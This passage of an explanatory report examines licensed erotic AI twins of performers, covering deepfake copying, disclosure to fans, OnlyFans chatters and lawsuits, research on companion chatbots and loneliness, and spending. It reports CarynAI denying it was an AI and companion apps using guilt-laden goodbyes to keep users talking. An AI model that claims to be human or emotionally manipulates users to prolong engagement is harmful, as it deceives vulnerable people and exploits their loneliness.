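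Location limits all of these laws. Much of the stolen material is on overseas hosts, beyond the reach of domestic rules, according to a report quoted in Security Affairs' *AI Deepfakes Used to Impersonate OnlyFans Creators in New Scam*. British prosecutors can charge a man in Britain who requests a fake from abroad, but only if they can find him.

### Whether a licensed twin reduces the copying

Some performers who expect to be copied anyway hope that a contract for an official twin will strengthen their legal position. Kiki Daire told Klein in September 2025 that she owned her AI because she had signed with the site Spicey AI, and that this gave her "a leg to stand on" against copies. Spicey AI closed within months. Rachael Cavalli, who had signed with another twin service for similar reasons, said she had no time to search for companies misusing her image.

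Elaina St James's case is a more direct test because she has a twin on OhChat. Malwarebytes reports that scammers animated a photograph of her, cloned her voice and posted the result on TikTok. It is unclear whether this happened before or after her official twin went on sale, but having the twin gives her no power to stop them.

An official twin might reduce copying by fans who just want an AI version of a performer and will pay for a good one. It does little to stop scammers, who want the fans' money and can imitate a woman whether or not she sells a twin. It also can't satisfy people who want a copy because the performer didn't agree to it. Morgpie, an OnlyFans model, told KQED in May 2026 that for many people "the lack of consent is very attractive".

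A licensed twin could make some fakes more convincing. Malwarebytes advises fans to look for flaws in a deepfake, such as the distorted teeth and frozen eyebrows in the video of St James. A fan who knows that Phillips sells an AI version of herself may see the same flaws and assume he has found the official one. Someone who makes his own sexual images of her could also tell a court he thought she allowed it because she sells such images. That argument should fail if he used another tool and never checked, because her agreement with OhChat does not give everyone permission. But she would not face the argument if she had never licensed a twin.

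No published study compares how often people copy performers who have licensed twins and performers who don't. OhChat could keep a public list of its official twins and pay for takedowns on its creators' behalf, which would help most performers more than a contract they have to enforce themselves.

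## Whether fans know what they are paying for, and whether it harms them

People who pay for Lily AI almost certainly know they are buying software, since its name includes "AI" and Phillips promotes it as a digital twin. They may not understand how little of Phillips is in it, and knowing it is software may not protect them from becoming lonelier or spending too much. Researchers do not appear to have studied the customers of erotic AI twins, so the best evidence comes from studies of people who use other chatbots. Those studies suggest that a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while. People who use one heavily for months tend to have slightly lower well-being, but it is unclear which causes which.

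### What OhChat tells its customers

OhChat's advertising supports Nic Young's claim to Kemp that the company is clear about AI from the start. On Product Hunt, the company promises "the allure of an AI OnlyFans with the intimacy of an AI girlfriend" and presents Carmen Electra's character as a digital twin. Nobody who read that listing would expect to reach Electra herself.

Young said OhChat was just as clear throughout "the entire experience". That claim is harder to check because it depends on what a twin writes during a conversation. Neither Kemp nor TMZ reports asking a twin whether it is human.

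CarynAI failed this test, although its makers sold it openly as AI. In a chat quoted by the New York Post (2023), it replied, "I'm not an AI model, I'm Caryn Marjorie, your girlfriend." This may not have been deliberate deception, since the model was playing a woman, and a woman would deny being a computer program. OhChat could prevent such answers with a filter that detects the question and sends a fixed, truthful reply, but it is unclear whether it does.

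Customers can also know that a twin is software and still misunderstand it. Marjorie told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that her fans were "fully aware that it's an AI" but felt they were finally getting to know her, although most of what the twin told them about her was GPT-4's guesswork. Jenna Jameson encouraged the same impression when she told Us Weekly that her OhChat twin "still feels authentically me". To understand what he is paying for, a fan would need to know how much of the twin's talk is invented and whether the performer ever sees his messages.

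A fan would also need to know who else sees his conversations. Noé Campo, who runs a small companion site called Seewa AI, tells users that their conversations are encrypted and private, but he showed a reporter for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) that he can read all of them. There is no evidence that OhChat misleads its customers in this way, but Young has said that the company could use their conversations to improve its models.

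Disclosure matters more on live calls because callers can't tell from a convincing face that they are watching software. In *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (Nautilus, 2026), Anil Seth describes Griffin, a video avatar that is supposedly the first AI product people can't distinguish from a real person on a video call. Griffin has no known link to OhChat. If Lily AI's calls become that good, callers will have to rely on an on-screen label or on remembering what they bought.

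Young argued that constant reminders weren't in users' interest. They may not be in OhChat's interest either, because people in Marini and colleagues' experiment found images less arousing when they believed AI had made them.

### Who answers on OnlyFans

Private messages bring in up to 60% of some performers' revenue, according to LLMBase's summary of Wired. Busy creators therefore have a strong reason to answer everyone, and many hire agencies to do it for them. 404 Media describes these agencies as a well-documented industry, with dozens advertising chatters, the workers who write the replies. *OnlyFans Lawsuit Alleges Subscribers Unknowingly Talk with Paid 'Chatters'* summarises a complaint alleging that agencies often recruit low-paid workers in the Philippines or Venezuela.

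Software helps many of these workers. Passionfruit's *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned*, an undated guide apparently from 2023, describes a tool called Creatorboost that learns from a creator's old chats and suggests replies to new ones. It also keeps a profile of each fan, which records details such as his job or his cats and how much he has tipped. It identifies the biggest spenders in the inbox. The creator or her assistant chooses a reply and sends it.

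Having a person press send matters because OnlyFans bans fully automated chatbots, according to Passionfruit. The platform allows AI-made pictures if they are labeled and clearly show the verified creator who posts them. ConductAtlas' *AI Generated Content Must Be Labeled* (2026) quotes this rule from terms dated May 2026, which require a clear caption such as "#ai".

Phillips could therefore post labelled AI pictures of herself on her OnlyFans page, but a twin that answers fans by itself has to run elsewhere. The streamer Amouranth also ran a chatbot outside OnlyFans in 2023, and it reportedly made $34,000 on its first day. If OnlyFans still applies its rules as Passionfruit describes, a creator can't offer fans a chatbot there even if she tells them what it is, but she can send them messages written by software as long as a person clicks send.

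### Fans who sued

In the California case N.Z. v. Fenix, subscribers who had paid to talk to creators sued OnlyFans' operator and several agencies, alleging that chatters had impersonated the creators. They also alleged that agencies gave chatters telemarketing-style scripts to get as much money as possible from each fan, and that OnlyFans could have noticed one account logging in from several distant places.

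On 19 May 2026, the court dismissed most of the claims against OnlyFans. The site's subscription page offers fans the chance to "Direct message with this user", but the court held that this line was not part of the contract (Tushnet, 2026, *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans*). The terms of service say they are the entire agreement, and OnlyFans had disclosed that third parties might be involved. The fraud claims also failed because the plaintiffs hadn't specified which false statements each had seen and relied on, according to Internet Cases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part*.

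The ruling doesn't establish that the fans got what they paid for, because at this stage an American court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true and asks whether the law gives them a remedy. The court let the fans rewrite two contract claims against OnlyFans. It let a privacy claim against the agencies proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that agencies showed fans' names, photographs and viewing choices to chatters.

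Fans outside California may find it harder to sue in the United States. OnlyFans' terms require disputes to go to the courts of England and Wales. Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California* (2025) reports that the California court let residents of the state sue there anyway, but not three plaintiffs from elsewhere. Two Illinois men brought a similar case, and the title of The Village Voice's *OnlyFans, Chatter Scams, and the Long Road to England* suggests that it may end up in England.

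### Whether a labelled twin is more honest

These fans complained about being misled over who was writing to them, and selling a labelled twin is more honest on that point than using hidden chatters. A columnist in Riverfront Times' *OnlyFans Faces Another Class Action Suit From Five More Anonymous Plaintiffs* defends chatters by comparing them to the extra baristas a popular coffee shop hires. The comparison is weak, because a fan who pays to message Phillips cares who replies, while a customer buying a latte rarely cares who makes it. The columnist also points out that OnlyFans' terms forbid conduct likely to mislead other users.

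The twin keeps its advantage only if it doesn't contradict its label during the conversation. A twin that answered as CarynAI did would deceive the customer just as a chatter does, although he would have read the truth when he signed up. The notice in Character.AI's terms, which ConductAtlas also records, is a good model for a twin. It tells users that the chatbot is not a real person and that they should treat everything it says as fiction.

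Telling fans that an AI writes the messages also doesn't make the messages honest. A chatter who writes "I missed you" is lying about his identity and his feelings. The same line from a labelled twin is fiction, but it may affect a lonely customer in much the same way. A chatter can also notice that a fan is in serious trouble, though he has little reason to help if he is following a sales script. With a twin, software has to detect the problem and the company has to act on it.

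Fans who would otherwise have unknowingly paid to talk to a chatter are better informed with a labelled twin. But a creator can sell a twin and still hire chatters for her own page, so fans who choose her page over the twin may still be talking to a chatter without knowing it.

### How many people use romantic chatbots

About one in five American adults have chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partner, Axios reports, citing the Wheatley Institute. In Britain, a 2025 Autonomy Institute survey found that four in five 18- to 24-year-olds had used an AI companion and 17% had felt dependent on one, the Bureau reports.

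Other surveys use vaguer measures. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites one in which about a fifth of American high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. Many of those students could have been thinking of the same person. InsideHook's *How Will AI Porn Affect Real, Human Sex Lives?* (2026) cites a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, in which a quarter of young adults could imagine AI replacing their romantic and sexual relationships, though imagining this is very different from doing it.

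Lasting romances with chatbots are probably much rarer than one-off experiments. In *Living with AI Companions*, a study of Character.AI users, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) classified only 3.6% of those still using chatbots after a year as describing them as romantic or intimate partners. Character.AI isn't an erotic service, so the share among OhChat's customers is presumably higher. None of these surveys counts people who talk to a twin of a real performer.

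### Short-term relief

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarises experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. In one set, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos.

This is good evidence that talking to the chatbot caused the relief, because the researchers decided who talked to it. It supports Jameson's hope that her twin will give fans "a sense of being heard". But the experiments measured relief over minutes or days, and short-term relief may not make people less lonely over a year.

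*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a three-week trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the view that such chatbots are inherently addictive.

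The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With two equal groups of about 90, a simple comparison would usually miss a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). The participants also chatted because researchers asked them to, while a subscriber to Lily AI has chosen a woman he already finds attractive.

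### Longer use

In 2025, Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a larger trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

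Participants chose how long to talk, so lonelier people may have talked more. That result therefore doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness, though people often cite it as proof. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so its random assignment can only show differences between kinds of use, and these were modest. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. Voice seemed better than text at first, but its advantage shrank among heavy users, which is relevant to a service that sells voice notes and calls.

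Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for longer, surveying 1,182 people and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who did had slightly lower well-being at the end. Through this continued use, each additional standard deviation of early use was associated with later well-being that was only about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

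Spending less time with people in person explained much of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, which fits the idea that chatbots replace human company. But the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. A man who loses his friends might become unhappy and then talk to a chatbot more. Almost two-thirds of the original participants didn't take the follow-up survey, and their experiences may have been different.

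The strongest evidence that AI use can cause loneliness comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States from using more than 30 AI assistants. A randomly chosen half lost access for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small change that would move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile.

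The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Giving up AI didn't improve participants' mood or general psychological well-being.

This finding doesn't apply well to Lily AI because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some became more sociable because they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to the chatbot, and few men could replace an erotic chatbot this way. The experiment does show that a chatbot can reduce human contact without anyone intending it. Time with a twin could do the same if it replaces time with friends, but it would do less harm if it replaces pornography.

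### Why averages may hide both help and harm

The same chatbot may help one person and harm another, which would leave an average effect near zero. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) argues this from interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI. It found that the same systems intensified users' existing emotional states, with good results for some and bad ones for others.

The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* reported comfort and validation, and some found that an AI partner complemented their formal mental health treatment. They also described becoming too attached and losing some of their sense of reality. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, found that some had missed real-life engagements to spend more time on the site. Some described themselves as "uninterested in anything else anymore".

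These accounts show that serious harm is possible, but not how common it is, because people with dramatic stories are more likely to post about them or volunteer for an interview. But an average across hundreds of users can look harmless even when a few of them are in serious difficulty.

### When a chatbot makes it hard to leave

Companies can also make their chatbots more harmful by design. De Freitas analysed 1,200 goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps and found that 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, the Bureau reports. Some replies appealed to the user's guilt, while others implied that he was about to miss something or couldn't leave. In a follow-up study, such replies increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

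The follow-up is better evidence of cause than a survey, but "14 times" can mean only a few extra messages, because people normally write little or nothing after saying goodbye. De Freitas and his colleagues found that people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and that manipulative replies made them more likely to want to quit the app.

OhChat may not have been among the six apps, and nobody has published a similar test of its twins. Such a test would be easy to run, since a tester only has to say goodbye to a twin many times and classify its replies. A possessive reply might be more effective from a twin than from an invented girlfriend, because the fan already cares what the real woman thinks of him.

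### Attachment to a real, living person

Long before chatbots existed, people formed attachments to performers who didn't know them. The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called this "parasocial interaction" in the 1950s, when television viewers were beginning to feel they knew the presenters. Later studies of celebrity worship by John Maltby and others linked the most intense attachments to anxiety and depression, though they found only correlations. Milder attachments are a common part of being a fan.

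A twin changes this kind of attachment because it replies to fans. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) identifies this as the main difference between a chatbot and a television personality, since the replies encourage people to treat the chatbot as a social partner. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* suggests that the illusion of reciprocity may make the bond stronger than ordinary attachment to a celebrity. That effect is plausible but untested for licensed twins.

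Knowing that a character is artificial doesn't prevent attachment. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) studied fans of Neuro-sama, an AI character that streams online. They understood that she was software but preferred to think of her as a friend or a daughter, and some thought being artificial was an advantage because it made her more consistent than a human streamer. This weakens Phillips's condition that people should understand what they are interacting with, since fans can meet it and still become deeply attached.

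Unlike Neuro-sama, Lily AI is copied from a real woman, and fans could turn up at that woman's house. A fan who has spent months in an apparently mutual relationship with the twin may feel that Phillips owes him some recognition. Or the twin might satisfy him, so that he demands less of her. Studies of wholly invented companions can't settle which is more likely, because those companions have no real woman for users to approach.

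Competition from Phillips herself may limit fans' attachment to Lily AI. Noelle Perdue, a porn historian and former producer, told InsideHook that most people want their fantasies to include a connection with another person, and that this person must be able to reject them, so she expects users to get bored with AI pornography. If she is right, many fans will try Lily AI for a month and then return to Phillips's own page.

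Some of CarynAI's customers were attached to it. When the service failed after its chief executive's arrest, paying users were distraught, according to 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI*. A performer's right to delete her twin at any time is an important protection for her, but it also means that a fan can suddenly lose his companion.

### What fans spend

CarynAI charged $1 a minute, and Fortune reported that more than 1,000 users spent from ten minutes to several hours a day with it. At that price, three hours a day would cost $5,400 over a 30-day month. Most users must have spent far less, because the twin's first-week revenue averaged about $72 per user, or roughly ten minutes a day.

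OhChat's monthly packages limit the bill. The developer of another companion site, OpenCharacter, told the Bureau that its average user spent about 30 minutes a day on it and the top 1% spent three to four hours. At CarynAI's price, the average user would pay $900 a month, and someone who spent three and a half hours a day would pay $6,300. Both would pay far less for OhChat's most expensive package. It cost $40 a month in September 2026, according to TMZ's article on Brandi Glanville's twin, up from $29.99 in June 2025. Message quotas or extra charges might narrow the gap.

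Under per-minute billing, a person who talks for three and a half hours also brings the company seven times as much money as the average user. OhChat charges flat fees, so it has less reason to prolong each conversation, but it still needs customers to renew or upgrade.

Seewa AI, which also relies on subscriptions, offers ten free messages a day and charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month beyond that. Campo has built a system that emails users who haven't replied for several days, with messages such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" OhChat could do something similar, since its characters can message users first on Telegram, according to Young.

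Such tactics may be tempting because few users pay. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and about $100 in monthly revenue when Campo spoke to the Bureau. At $12.49 each, that would be about eight subscribers, or 2% of users. Seewa AI is small and new, and OhChat may do much better with famous performers. OhChat has not published how much of its revenue comes from its heaviest spenders, so it is unclear whether it depends on them.

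A twin could save money for a fan who already spends heavily on private messages. Someone who replaces $100 a month of paid messages with a $9.99 subscription saves about $90 and no longer deals with a chatter whose software has marked him as a big spender. Other fans may pay for both, as Julian Shaw hopes. He told Polyester that using his twin was like having "a sip of wine before you buy the bottle".

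If OhChat bills live calls by the minute, as their cost might justify, it could have the same incentives CarynAI had. Its most lifelike feature would then also be the one that most directly earns it money for keeping a lonely caller on the line.
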